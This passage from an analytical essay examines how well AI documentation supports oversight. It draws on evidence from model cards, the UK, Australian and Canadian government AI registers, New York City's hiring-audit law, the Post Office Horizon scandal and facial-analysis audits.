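*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten model cards with published guidelines on AI ethics. All ten covered the quality of the training or evaluation, but none explained how anyone would keep the model accurate over time, the topic under which the guidelines mention human oversight.

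Even a detailed model card may be wrong. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between the performance developers claimed and the performance others got when they used the models.

Most of these cards are voluntary, and many describe general-purpose models whose developers don't know who will use them. Firm A knows its customers and has a specific job for the reviewers, so it has less excuse for leaving anything blank. The most relevant finding from the studies is that when nobody checks, developers say much more about what their model can do than about how it fails.

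### Government registers

Public registers are a test of whether compulsory publication does better. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard began with six published reports from pilots, according to the OECD's public-sector innovation observatory. It had only 33 records by January 2025, and the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised the slow progress. The Government Digital Service counted 59 by May that year, and *Designing transparency for government AI* gives a later total of 125.

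Most of this growth came after the government made records compulsory for central departments and set a deadline. Departments had until the end of 2025 to publish records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March 2025, and they met the deadline. This is good evidence that a rule with a deadline produces records. But departments identified the tools themselves, and the target didn't cover their associated public bodies, which means many tools could still be missing from the 125 records.

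The count also does not show how specific the entries are. Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published* reports that the records cover the role of trained staff when officials use a tool to make quicker decisions. A department can describe that role without giving a test result. For example, "The head of recruitment is responsible, and a trained officer reviews each recommendation" would identify who is responsible and where a human reviews the output. A reader would still not know how long the officer has for each review or how many errors the officer catches. The government is considering recommendations for a future update, which could add a field for test results.

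#### Australia

Australia asks a more searching question. Under the Australian government's AI impact assessment tool, agencies should consider how to define clearly "how ultimate responsibility for the decision is retained" when AI analyses data or recommends an outcome. The questions follow the system's life:

- During design, can the decision-maker override the AI, and will the system make sure they consider everything the law requires?
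- During use, what information does the decision-maker need, and what record will they keep of their reasoning?
- If the system's purpose changes, how will the agency review and test it again?

The second question is especially useful. If Employer B's reviewer had to write one sentence on why she accepted a low score, she would at least have to find a reason. But at 30 seconds a sentence, 300 files would take two and a half hours of her six-hour day, so she might copy the same sentence instead. An agency instructed to "consider" such measures can also do so and then do nothing.

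Since February 2025, Australian agencies have had to separately publish a statement on how they use AI. A year later, ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) announced research led from the University of Sydney, which found that many agencies' statements were hard to find or uninformative.

Outsiders can still learn from poor statements by tracking how they change. ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* describes a project that saves successive versions of the statements and compares their wording. The comparison would show if an agency quietly removed a promise that a person would review each decision, but not if the agency kept the promise on its website and stopped doing the reviews.

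#### Canada

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a federal department to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before a system goes live and to publish the result. A senior official is responsible for completing it. The score places the system on one of four levels, which affect what the department must do. As first issued, the directive required a person to make the final decision at the two highest levels.

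Safeguards can also lower a system's risk score. In the version of the scoring that Canada used in the early 2020s, a department that earned at least 80 per cent of the available points for safeguards could deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. The third level started just above 50 per cent. With this deduction, a system with a risk score of 55 per cent would fall to the second level, where no person had to make the final decision.

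This gives departments a good reason to add safeguards, but also a reason to describe them too favourably. Departments answer the questions themselves, so an optimistic answer about staff training could help remove the requirement for a human decision. Canada's form has more influence on how a system works than a form that officials merely file, so it matters more that somebody checks the answers.

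### Formal compliance in New York

Critics of documentation fear that organisations will complete the paperwork and change nothing else. New York City's Local Law 144 offers some support for this. Since July 2023, it has required employers to have their hiring tools audited for bias every year, publish a summary of each audit and notify candidates.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites research that found only 19 audits in the first six months. In a separate study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them.

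Human oversight can affect that decision. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgment. Employer B could write that its reviewers give the ranking the same weight as experience and qualifications, and conclude that the tool needs no audit. But with 72 seconds per file, the reviewers might follow the ranking nearly every time. The employer would then have avoided an audit by describing the reviewers' role, without improving any decision.

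When an employer does commission an audit, the rules leave much to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole process, including the people. An audit of Firm A's software alone would not show whether Employer B's reviewers correct the software's bias or add their own.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same review. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75 per cent never reached the department in charge. DLA Piper adds that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology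 office.

A later state audit of the city's own use of AI also criticised the city for relying on voluntary risk assessments and on agencies to report their own tools (City & State, 2026). The city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023.

New York's experience shows that publishing records achieves little if employers can exempt themselves and the inspector does not look closely. The records were still useful, because state auditors found the problems by reading what companies had published, which would have been impossible if the audits had stayed private. The department has since agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a published study of how such tools affect employees.

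### Evidence after harm

Few organisations surveyed by Chappidi and colleagues had faced outside questions about their records. But a record that nobody asks about for years can become decisive after people are harmed, as happened in the UK's Post Office scandal.

Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, using records from a faulty accounting system called Horizon that showed money missing. Horizon was not AI, but the case shows how records from a system and records about it can both work. Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, also kept a log of known errors. When a group of the postmasters sued, the Post Office at first resisted handing over that log. It became important evidence, and in December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls.

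The log helped the postmasters prove their case, but it had not stopped the prosecutions. People inside Fujitsu knew about errors, while defendants and courts did not. For Firm A, the equivalent would be an engineer's note that the tool skips scans, in a folder that neither Employer B nor the nurse can open. An oversight record can prevent this if it requires Firm A to tell Employer B about a defect within, say, two days of finding it.

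The case also shows why a system's records need protection. One survey participant described staff changing figures before an audit and restoring them afterwards. If staff can do this, a court may rely on a false log. Employer B should therefore keep the original entry whenever somebody edits one, along with the time of the edit and the editor's name.

### Public, tested and enforced records

Defenders of documentation can reply that most of the disappointing results come from records that nobody outside the developer checked. Records might work much better if the public could read them, someone tested them and a regulator enforced them.

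The best support for the idea that testing changes what developers do comes from facial analysis. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified people's gender from photographs. The software did worst on darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested it again and reported in 2019 that all three companies had released new versions, and that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not covered, had error rates of 31 and 23 per cent for the same group.

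The companies were not randomly selected, may have been planning improvements anyway, and knew which test to prepare for. Still, the timing and the comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggest that publishing a specific failure, with a test that others could repeat, contributed to the changes, which no regulator had to order.

These measurements came from outsiders rather than from developers' own records, so they support only part of the reply. Enforcement has produced more records in the UK, though not necessarily better oversight. Publicity alone did little to improve Australia's statements. Testing seems to matter most, because a developer can answer a vague criticism by rewriting a sentence but has to change the product to improve a measured error rate.

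Firm A could apply this by publishing the method and result of its trial, in which reviewers restored 40 of 100 wrongly rejected applicants. Employer B or a regulator could then repeat the trial with new applications. Firm A should prevent its engineers from seeing those applications beforehand, because the engineers could otherwise improve the result for the test cases without helping the next nurse who uploads a scan.
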